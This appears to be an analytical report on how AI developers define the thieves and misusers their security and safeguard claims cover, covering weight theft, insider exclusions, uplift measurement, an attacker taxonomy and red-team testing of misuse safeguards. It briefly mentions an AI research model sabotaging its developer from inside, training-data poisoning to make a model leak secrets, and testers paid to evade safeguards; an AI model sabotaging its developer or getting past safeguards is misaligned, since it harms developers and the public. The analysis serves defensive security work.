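Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar division in their later study. Some experts with a traditional cybersecurity background doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals were necessary or worth the cost. Most experts with an intelligence background considered these measures essential against states.

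### Why the price of an attack misleads

The same break-in can cost some attackers much more than others, so its cost is a poor substitute for the levels when describing security. In RAND's example, a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser is estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop. An OC3 team would have to spend half its budget on it, while a state that acquired the flaw last year for another operation can reuse it for very little.

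Such flaws can stay useful for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an earlier finding that an average of 6.9 years passes between when an exploit developer discovers a zero-day and when someone else publicly discloses it.

States can also get zero-days without buying them. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese regulations require researchers and organisations with any presence in China to report the vulnerabilities they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers. Attackers at OC4 or OC5 could also break into the systems researchers use to report flaws to software companies, which would give them a steady supply of new ones.

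Reusing a flaw still carries some risk, because each use could expose it and spoil it for other operations. How much the state would lose depends on what else it wants to do with the flaw, so a defender can't work that out from a price list.

A company that says "stealing our weights would cost $5 million" is describing an attacker who starts from nothing. A state that already has the right tools might do it for $50,000. RAND's definitions handle this better because they list the budget for the specific operation separately from the infrastructure the attacker already has. But terms like "major" and "vast" infrastructure are much vaguer than a dollar figure, and infrastructure matters most at the highest levels.

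### Stealing ideas instead of weights

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They kept the five capacity levels and consulted 20 experts, ten in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely in their own time.

Weights are large files that a company can keep on a few servers, and to steal them a thief may have to move terabytes of data without being noticed. An insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who has worked on it, and some insights are short enough that a thief might learn them just by overhearing a phone call.

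Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, 38 from the earlier framework and six new. The new ones are watching or listening from outside a building, doing the same with devices hidden inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of people in casual conversation, exploiting what former employees know, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

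They also give insights their own security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and rename the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5. A company might reasonably aim for WSL4 but only ISL2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. A claim such as "We are at level 4" is therefore incomplete unless the company specifies what it is protecting.

Several vectors were feasible even for OC1 attackers, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees, tricking staff and compromised software from suppliers. These attacks rely mainly on the defender's mistakes, so they require little skill. The experts also rated attacks through people as highly feasible at every level. In the earlier study, bribery and extortion had both scored 1 at OC1 and OC2.

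The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. In 2024, a score stood for a range of probabilities. In the later study, each expert judged whether an attack was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined those answers into a five-point scale. A high score in the later study presumably means that many experts thought the attack was feasible, not that they thought it was likely to succeed.

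The earlier study also found vectors that weak attackers might use. Ten of the 38 scored above 1 at OC1, though none scored above 3. This is consistent with the ranking, since an OC5 operation can do anything an amateur can. But the ranking is less informative when the target is an idea. If a researcher explains unpublished work at conference dinners, a hobbyist at the table may learn as much as a trained spy, and the company's exposure depends more on the researcher's discretion than on who is listening.

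Former employees are harder to place on the scale because their rank depends on what they might take. A researcher with access to sensitive systems is an OC3 insider. After resigning, the researcher no longer has a login, so they may pose no greater risk of stealing weights than other outsiders with the same skills. But they still remember the ideas, so they may be almost as dangerous a source of insights as before. The definitions describe insiders "within the organization" and outsiders with no existing access, neither of which fits a former employee.

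The ranking still helps a company decide what to do first. Measures against OC1 attackers also remove easy routes for more capable attackers, and some attacks, such as tampering with hardware before delivery, remain difficult for weak attackers. But the ranking treats access as a resource that grows with rank, and a person with no money can have a great deal of access. A grid would rate resources and access to the particular asset separately, but customers would lose the single number that lets them compare two companies quickly.

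## How AI developers state which thieves their model weights are protected from

Since 2023, Anthropic has published a policy that ties the protection of its models to how dangerous they are. The ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, listed both the thieves the company aimed to stop and those it did not. Anthropic required this standard for several kinds of models, including those that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy but still uses the name ASL-3 for its stronger set of protections.

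### The thieves Anthropic listed in 2025

The list mixes several kinds of description.

| Group | Covered? | What the wording describes |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, terrorist organisations | Yes | Identity |
| Criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups | Yes | Identity |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes | Identity |
| Internal employees | Yes, with exceptions | Access |
| State-sponsored programmes using broad, non-targeted techniques | Yes | Identity, targeting and capability |
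| State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No | Identity and targeting |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attack chains using zero-days | No | Mostly capability |
| Sophisticated insiders | No | Access |
| Insiders compromised by a state | No | Access and identity |

Anthropic explained "non-targeted" techniques as those that did not involve new attack chains, meaning new series of steps that get an attacker to the target. But an attack can be targeted without being new. Suppose an intelligence service sends Anthropic's engineers phishing emails made with a kit that anyone can buy. Anthropic's claim excludes the service because it is specifically targeting the company, but also seems to cover it because its technique is old. The Defense Science Board found that capable attackers prefer the simplest method that works,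 so such cases are probably common.

Claims that depend on whether an attack is targeted are also hard to test. Any red team that Anthropic hires is targeting Anthropic, so it can imitate a non-targeted attack only by limiting itself to known techniques. After a real breach, the company might not know whether the attackers had sent the same email to a thousand other firms. The idea behind the distinction is sensible, since a state that attacks thousands of companies at once puts little effort into each. RAND's scale captures this more directly by grading the effort behind a single operation.

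The exclusion for about ten non-state groups comes closest to a capability tier, but Anthropic did not define "state-level" resources by budget or headcount. The ability to use zero-days doesn't distinguish these groups much either, since RAND's experts thought an ordinary criminal team would probably succeed with them. If a gang stole the weights using a zero-day, an outsider would have trouble telling whether it was one of the excluded groups.

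In its summary of the policy, Anthropic shortened the list to "non-state attackers", and it used a similar phrase, "non-state threat actors", when it put ASL-3 into effect the same month. The short version is wrong because the full list covered some state programmes and excluded some of the strongest non-state groups, as well as an engineer acting alone.

### What made an insider "sophisticated"

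The engineer's exclusion was new. Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders separately, so an insider no longer had to be both to be excluded. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" to a footnote.

The footnote defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider had persistent access to systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access. Insiders with neither kind of access were "basic", so an expert hacker in the marketing department could count as basic.

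The two definitions also overlap. An employee who can request temporary access but hasn't yet done so is a basic insider because they don't have access, and a sophisticated insider because they can request it. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated insiders from that promise.

This exclusion makes ASL-3 different from RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. SL3 is meant to stop insiders such as a senior researcher, but after May 2025 a company could have fully met ASL-3 without trying to stop them.

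These categories are harder to apply to people who work for other companies. Anthropic said it would document how its models met the standard even in a partner's environment, but the only workers the list mentions are "internal employees". It is therefore unclear whether a technician at a cloud company who can reach the servers counts as an employee, an insider or an outside attacker. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes a case from April 2026 that raised a similar question. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public. They did not get the weights, so the case doesn't count against the claim about theft. But they had a legitimate role at a supplier,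 so neither "internal employees" nor "criminal hacker groups" describes them well.

### Why Anthropic thought it could leave them out

Anthropic based these exclusions on how much the thieves would gain rather than how hard they would be to stop. It excluded states that specifically targeted the company, and the ten or so strongest non-state groups, because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. If a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, Anthropic expected to require the next standard, ASL-4. Version 2.2 described ASL-4 security as protection against "state-level adversaries" but did not yet specify it.

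On this reasoning, the developer needs to stop only thieves whom the model would make more dangerous, such as a terrorist group with little expertise, and strong security would stop them. A state could still steal the model, but it would gain less because it has its own weapons scientists.

The weakness in the argument is that whoever steals the weights may not be the one who uses them. A state could steal the weights for its own purposes and then lose them to a leak or give them to a proxy. An employee could post them online.

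Anthropic addressed part of this when it changed the insider wording. Its main worry about weapons was that many people would get access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also thought the few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. The other kind of model that required ASL-3 could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the danger with that kind was mostly that the AI itself might sabotage the company from inside.

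Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is more likely, but it gave no estimate of either probability. Theft is also harder to remedy. The same policy required Anthropic to find and fix jailbreaks promptly, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have downloaded. Even if few people could steal the weights, many could end up using them, because a single employee could publish the file.

The argument also depends on which harms the developer counts. In 2025 Anthropic had no threshold for cyber attacks, only a commitment to keep assessing the risk. Yet a model that finds software flaws is useful to an intelligence service even if it doesn't help that country's weapons scientists. This gap has become more important because Anthropic concluded before releasing Mythos 5 in 2026 that the model was a meaningful leap in offensive cyber capability, according to ai.rud.is. Offensive cyber was still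 not one of the four threats the company's policy formally rates.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone, because a developer that paused while others continued might leave the world less safe.

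| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Show that individuals and relatively small teams won't become much more dangerous; take precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model | Extend the argument to well-resourced, well-staffed attackers; security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
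| Automate or dramatically speed up top-level research | Explore unconventional ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers; log and analyse all critical AI development | Extend the argument to teams backed by top-tier states, and to insiders with the most access, including the chief executive; roughly SL4 |

In this policy, "RAND SL4" is a recommendation for what developers should achieve once models reach the second or third row, not a claim about Anthropic's security.

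The industry column also describes attackers more by capability than the 2025 list did. For new weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. A tester can learn much more from that description than from "terrorist organisation", but it describes the people who would use the weights, who may not be the ones who steal them.

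SL4 looks too low for the last row, because it doesn't cover leading states' top-priority operations. A leading state would surely mount one to steal a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that security should be strong enough to protect against the strongest plausible attackers, but stopping attackers that strong would take something closer to SL5.

Anthropic would also exclude some attackers because of the rules they have accepted, even if they might be able to steal a model. Those bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to count as threats to each other's weights, because they had agreed to rules about how to use such models. If one member later left the regime or cheated, another member's security claim would omit a potential thief even though its defences had not changed.

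### What the August 2026 report says about thieves

Anthropic's current policy no longer lists which thieves it covers and which it excludes. Anthropic found lists of controls too rigid for future models, so it now prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should make and which actors the argument should address. Its regular risk reports describe the protections it has in place. The second report came out on 14 August 2026 and is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

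According to ai.rud.is' summary, an appendix on weight security says that the ASL-3 protections are meant for cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new zero-day chains are out of scope. The summary describes the excluded states by their technique and does not mention whether they specifically target Anthropic. This makes the claim easier to test, but it is unclear whether the protections are meant to cover a state that uses ordinary phishing.

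Anthropic also acknowledged that no frontier AI developer, itself included, can currently stop these attackers reliably. In 2025 it had said that such states would gain little from the model. A customer who accepts that reason for excluding them can stop worrying about them, but has no such reassurance if they are excluded because nobody can reliably keep them out. The wording of the exclusion alone would not show which reason a company had.

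Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It uses a growing number of computing sites, run by companies whose security varies in maturity. Models are also improving faster than defences. Anthropic's own safeguards add to the incentive to steal, because a stolen copy without them becomes more attractive by comparison as Anthropic checks customers more carefully and makes it harder to copy a model's abilities from its answers.

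The appendix lists ten controls. They include limits on how fast data can leave the network, which make it slow to move a very large file, and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Others allow only approved software to run, or make privileged users log in again every hour. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, but redacted the caveats and did not say which controls they apply to. With no other information, the chance that any particular control has a hidden caveat is 60%.

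The secrecy has a good reason, since publishing a weakness would help thieves. An independent reviewer could check the redacted parts, but the policy requires an outside review in only two cases. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, requests one. The second is when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic said in August that its models had not crossed it. The policy also requires Anthropic to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. They can object if the public version is misleading, but some of them may be among the insiders whom the security claim doesn't cover.

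A claim about ASL-3 doesn't necessarily cover every model a company owns, so whether Anthropic's weights are safe from criminals may depend on the model. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 protections and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 only. In 2025 Anthropic said ASL-2 security was likely to thwart "most opportunistic attackers".

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the European code

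Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels more directly. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could help poorly resourced attackers cause mass casualties, SL3 for models that substantially accelerated AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. Google DeepMind noted that whether it adopted these recommendations might depend on whether other developers did the same.

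It justified the low first level much as Anthropic did, by arguing that stolen weights could do great damage but that attackers with few resources were unlikely to be able to steal them. This argument has the same weakness as Anthropic's, because a poorly resourced attacker could download a copy that a more capable thief had published. The two companies still chose different levels of protection, since SL2 is meant to stop a lone professional, while ASL-3 was meant to stop organised cybercrime groups.

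OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 mostly lists types of security measures, such as access management and several layers of defence, and doesn't rank potential thieves by capability. An auditor can check whether these measures exist, but a customer whose competitor is backed by a foreign government can't tell from the list whether OpenAI intends to stop that government from stealing the weights.

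A March 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would have required signatories to meet at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final text, from July 2025, instead has each company write its own "Security Goal". The goal must cover threats from non-state outsiders and insiders, and the company must take account of its models' current and expected capabilities.

The change gives companies flexibility but removes the grades. "Insider threats" could mean anyone from a receptionist to the head of research. A company that defended only against employees without access to the weights, as Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed, could argue that its goal included insiders. The draft would have made that argument harder, because SL3 also covers senior researchers.

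### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at about the third of RAND's five levels. In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Without the reviews, outsiders can't check which measures were missing or how the reviewers chose the level.

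Accounts of the story differ on the rating. Faisal and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) both put the companies "at or just below" SL3. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) uses "at or below" in the article but "below" in the summary above it. The difference matters because a company below SL3 has fully reached only SL2, and the step between the two levels is large.

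Because SL3 can mean either a list of measures or the result of stopping certain attackers, "just below SL3" is ambiguous too. If an auditor checks 50 measures and finds 49 in place, the company is just below SL3 as a list. But if the missing measure is the one that prevents researchers from copying the weights, a researcher who wanted to steal them could, and the company is far from stopping the attackers at that level.

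Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The word "fully" makes most sense if she was thinking of SL-3 as a list of requirements that the companies had partly met.

Readers could have predicted something like this about Anthropic from its own documents. Since May 2025, the company's security claim had excluded insiders with access to the weights, so it fell short of SL3. Such an insider might still fail to steal the weights, because a company's defences may stop more people than it promises to stop. For example, the rule that two people must approve access would make theft harder for a dishonest researcher whom the claim excludes.

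Press accounts mostly left out this point when they reduced the level to labels. Faisal explains that a company at level 3 can keep out cybercrime syndicates and other groups without state backing, but not skilled government hackers. He doesn't mention insiders, whom SL3 covers but Anthropic excludes. The headline of ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) warns that Chinese hackers could steal the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. They may well be able to, but so might any other state with similar resources. Anthropic had already said in August that it could not reliably stop the most advanced state attacks.

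According to Mehta, the story appeared soon after US officials revealed that both companies had developed software that could break some encryption standards. An intelligence service would want a model that can do this, so Anthropic's 2025 argument that states would gain little from stealing its models can't apply to such a model.

Rosen said better protection would require the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

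Rosen also wanted the US government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. These would help companies make security claims as well as improve their defences, because much of the evidence about top state operations is secret. Without access to it, a company has to guess how capable its strongest attackers are before saying whether it can stop them.

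## How AI developers describe the people who might misuse a model

People who misuse a model, unlike thieves who steal its weights, are usually its users, so the developer can refuse their requests, watch for suspicious patterns, close their accounts or report them to the police. The developer has to do this while serving many harmless users, some of whom ask about the same subjects for good reasons.

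A model can help an attacker a little or a lot, so misuse does not simply succeed or fail as a theft does. A developer making a claim about misuse therefore has to say what attackers can already do, as well as how good they are at getting past its defences.

Under Anthropic's current policy, trusted users can be exempt from the filters that block dangerous requests. A vetted biologist with such an exemption needs no skill at evading the filters, and so resembles an insider in a claim about theft. A claim that described attackers only by skill and budget would leave this person out.

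### Two reasons for excluding someone

A claim about misuse might exclude a foreign weapons laboratory because the safeguards wouldn't stop it, or because uplift is low, meaning the laboratory can do almost as much without the model.

Suppose a novice has a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack without the model and a 2% chance with it. The model makes the novice 20 times as likely to succeed, an uplift of 1.9 percentage points. If a laboratory's chance rises from 90% to 91%, the model makes little difference to it. A skilled private team is harder to classify. If its chance rises from 30% to 36%, it is only 1.2 times as likely to succeed, but its uplift of six percentage points is about three times the novice's.

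Whether the model "adds little" for a skilled team depends on whether the developer measures the increase in the team's chance of success as a multiple or in percentage points. Percentage points are more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying them by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successful attacks. By that measure, one skilled team is more worrying than one novice but less worrying than 100 novices.

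An attacker can fall into any of four cases.

| | The model helps them a little | The model helps them a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **The safeguards would stop them** | Little danger even if the safeguards fail | The claim depends on the safeguards |
| **The safeguards wouldn't stop them** | The developer can exclude them at little cost | Excluding them leaves a serious danger |

A developer that says only "this claim does not cover state actors" could mean either case in the bottom row. A government may need to prepare for attacks in only one of those cases.

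The two reasons also need different evidence. Testers find out whether an attacker could get past the safeguards by trying to do so themselves. To measure uplift, they need people as skilled as the attacker and a version of the model without safeguards, since otherwise they might mistake the model's refusal for a lack of ability. A finding of low uplift may not hold for the next model, even if the attacker and the safeguards stay the same.

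*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case. An "inability" safety case is based on the model lacking the dangerous capability, while a control safety case relies on safeguards. If a model is too weak to help experts but strong enough to help novices, the developer may need an inability case for experts and a control case for novices.

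Zhang focuses mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their developers can't monitor or recall the copies, and skilled users can remove the safeguards. A claim about such a model therefore has to rest mostly on low uplift.

### The baseline for uplift

Uplift depends on what the attacker would otherwise use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold for models that could help novices create known biological or chemical threats. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which quotes the threshold, the baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

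Researchers can also measure uplift in a trial. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices who used several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices who had only internet search. Such a test doesn't measure the practical skills that making a weapon also takes.

Comparing models with a fixed past date keeps small increases in risk from going unnoticed. If each of ten successive models made novices 20% more likely to succeed than the one before, each increase would look modest, but together they would make success about six times as likely. But a comparison with 2021 doesn't show what a company would achieve by withholding its new model, because an attacker could use a competitor's. Zhang warns that companies with different assumptions about attackers are measuring from "a different zero".

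### What twelve developers wrote

Zhang surveyed the twelve developers that had published safety policies for their most advanced models by 21 April 2026. Zhang copied every description of an attacker from the policies' passages on offensive cyber operations and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table summarizes the results.

| Developer | Attackers who might seek weapons | Attackers who might use a model for hacking |
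|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person, such as one with undergraduate-level understanding |
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | None |
| G42 | A person with only introductory experience of biology | "Even a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | Those with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
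| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | An expert; a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced, highly skilled groups | None directly, but a month's work by human experts serves as a yardstick |
| Microsoft | People with a scientific or technical education; experts with PhDs | Anyone from a low-skilled person to a well-resourced expert |
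| OpenAI | "Novice" actors; experts; terrorists | People acting alone; professional hackers |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI | None | None |

Magic's description of an undergraduate is the most useful one for a tester because it specifies skill, time and money. Few students have $1 million to spend on computing, but a company could run the test by hiring a talented student and providing the computing. To test for "a determined actor", the company would first have to decide almost everything about that person.

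The word "novice" can describe different people. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A recent biology graduate with $50,000 could be a novice under OpenAI's definition but not under the safety case's. If OpenAI tested its safeguards with the safety case's novices in mind, its evidence wouldn't cover everyone its own threshold describes.

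Four of the twelve policies describe no attackers, and Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly not published such descriptions either. This gap is significant because open-weight developers can do the least about misuse after a release.

Several companies say they want their tests to be realistic, but what counts as realistic depends on the attacker. If a model completes a harmful task on 3% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 14% in five attempts and 95% in 100. An attacker with plenty of money and time can try 100 times, but this helps only if they can recognise the attempt that worked, which a novice may not be able to do.

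*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar vagueness in other parts of such policies. It scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scoring involves judgement and covers what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

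How a framework describes attackers may have legal consequences. California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework never describes any attackers, it would be hard to show that the developer had broken a promise about them.

### How Anthropic's description changed

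Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists the July version as current. That version keeps the phrase "basic technical backgrounds" for the lower of its two weapons thresholds and gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example. The policy's description of more capable attackers has changed at least twice since March 2025.

| Version | More capable attackers |
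|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes |
| April 2026 | Moderately resourced teams backed by experts |
| July 2026 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs |

The April wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the version in Zhang's survey. It dropped the word "state", so a private group with the same resources could count too. Anthropic revised the threshold again in May. Readers can't tell whether the change from "moderately resourced" to "well-resourced" means that Anthropic now has stronger attackers in mind, because the earlier descriptions gave no budget.

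The July version is clearer about uplift. A model reaches the threshold if a team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This describes the attackers partly by their lack of such a specialist. A programme that already employs one would gain less from the model, which may be why the threshold doesn't focus on such programmes.

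Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Zhang, who quotes the model's *System Card* (2026), the company acknowledged that after extensive evaluations it couldn't confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It also warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

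Opus 4.6 might still not have helped such a programme much. But a developer in this position can't exclude states by arguing that they would gain little, which was part of Anthropic's reason in 2025 for not protecting its weights against them. To be accurate, the developer would have to say that the uplift was unknown.

Such uncertainty may be common, because tests are better at finding dangerous capabilities than at ruling them out. If an expert gets useful help from a model, the test shows that the model can provide it, but if the expert gets none, the model may be unable to help, or the expert may have had too little time or asked the wrong questions. In August 2026, OpenAI likewise said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra, and was still assessing this under its Preparedness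 Framework.

### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker by grading six attributes separately.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Writes prompts in existing products | Runs their own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around models | Changes a model's weights | Does what the field thought impossible |
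| Prior domain knowledge | None | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions | Can plan an approach | Can carry out the work and solve problems alone | Has mastered the field and can innovate |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | About 4–12 people with an informal leader | 12–30 people with defined roles | 30–100 people under central command | 100 or more, with knowledge that outlasts individual members |
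| Infrastructure | Public resources | Restricted resources that someone else controls | Purpose-built resources of their own | Large, lasting facilities | – |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

The first attribute draws on STIX, a language for sharing information about cyber threats. STIX has seven levels of attacker sophistication: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. They range from attackers who use existing tools without understanding them to attackers who discover and exploit unknown weaknesses. Zhang kept this progression but applied it to AI, so the two scales aren't interchangeable. A hacker rated expert in STIX might have no experience with AI beyond typing questions into a chatbot, which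 is Tier 1 on Zhang's scale.

Zhang's most useful decision is probably to separate skill with AI from knowledge of the subject. Most of the company policies describe someone only as "low-skilled" or "an expert", without specifying the skill. Sandia's matrix separates computer knowledge from physical knowledge, but it dates from long before attackers could get either from a model.

### Two attackers with the same total

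Suppose two attackers each want to black out a city. One is an engineer with a grudge who has worked on a power company's control systems for 20 years but has never written software. The other is a group of five programmers who know how to retrain AI models but know nothing about power systems or hacking.

| Attribute | Engineer | Programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | 1 | 4 |
| Prior domain knowledge | 4 | 1 |
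| Organisation | 1 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | 2 (access through work) | 3 (their own servers) |
| Money | 2 ($5,000) | 3 ($200,000) |
| Time | 5 (a year) | 2 (a week) |
| **Total** | **15** | **15** |

Zhang doesn't add up the tiers, but a company that wanted a single overall grade might, and it would give these attackers the same one. The engineer knows what to attack but needs a model to write the software, while the programmers can write software but need the model to teach them how a power grid works.

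A company that tested only whether its model answers questions about power grids would learn something about how much the model could help the programmers, but almost nothing about how much it could help the engineer. It could imitate the programmers by hiring software developers for a week. Imitating the engineer would take testers who know control systems but can't program, and they would need months.

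Safeguards would also affect the engineer and the programmers differently. Closing the engineer's account might end the project, but the programmers could switch to an open-weight model on their own servers, where the company's safeguards wouldn't apply. The company would therefore need to know how much more its model would help the programmers than the open one would.

### Where the tier boundaries come from

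The taxonomy is a master's project, and Zhang took most of its boundaries from research on terrorism and cybercrime done for other purposes. For example, the tiers for organisation rely on a study of 254 cases of terrorist organisation between 1970 and 2007.

The spending boundaries between tiers are based partly on 40 jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The higher tiers are based on far fewer cases, including the September 11 attacks, at about $900,000 in 2026 prices, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's programme to make the nerve agent sarin, at about $69 million. Zhang calls the top tier a preliminary attempt.

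The evidence on how long plots take is weaker. One source is a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases, but only 272 had usable dates. About a quarter of those 272 plots took longer than 285 days, so Zhang's top tier, set at over six months, would include many ordinary plots.

The other source is the security company Mandiant's data on how long intruders stay in a network before someone detects them. The median in 2025 was 14 days. This figure depends as much on the defenders as on the attackers' patience, because a group that prepared for a year and was caught on its third day would count as three days. Zhang acknowledges that the two sources measure different phases of an attack and treats both as rough proxies.

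Nobody has tested whether different people would grade the same attacker the same way. Zhang, who designed the taxonomy, judged that it met 13 criteria from a published method. One criterion is that tiers shouldn't overlap, but by headcount a group of four fits both of the lowest tiers for organisation.

Zhang's own examples show how graders might disagree. One is a radicalised graduate researcher with minimal experience of AI beyond consumer products. That matches Tier 1 for technical sophistication, but Zhang assigns Tier 2, which is for people who run their own models. Zhang also assigns Tier 3 to a criminal group that rents its infrastructure, although the definitions put resources that someone else controls in Tier 2.

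These differences would change a test. At Tier 1, the person playing the researcher would get an ordinary account, while at Tier 2 they would get a model to run themselves, perhaps without the developer's monitoring. Giving ten evaluators the same written descriptions and comparing their grades would be a simple check of the taxonomy. Until someone does this, two companies that report the same grades may mean different attackers.

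### Testers as stand-ins for attackers

Developers can't ask real attackers to test their safeguards, so they hire people to imitate attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, set out five principles for evaluating safeguards in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. As Clymer and colleagues apply them, the developer first describes the attacker and the route to harm in detail, then describes its safeguards, gathers evidence about them, and assembles that evidence into a safety case.

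The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case as a response to the difficulty of using test results to make decisions. If testers needed 40 hours to get harmful answers from a model, for instance, the developer still has to decide whether that would deter a real attacker. Three of the six people who wrote the safety case worked at the Institute.

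In the example, specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to large-scale harm. Each tester tries to get the model to fulfil as many as possible, and the developer records how many they manage and how long it takes. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. It then uses the testers' time to estimate how long real novices would have to spend.

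The testing works only if the testers are at least as good as the attackers. The safety case therefore includes a separate claim that the testers are more capable on average than novices, have comparable resources and are motivated to succeed. To support this claim, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them for succeeding and gives them at least as much information as a novice could get. The testers shouldn't own shares in the company, because they might then profit from failing to evade the safeguards.

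Even good testers can't break the law as a real attacker might, for example to avoid being identified after the developer closes an account. Specialists therefore have to estimate how much time illegal methods would save an attacker.

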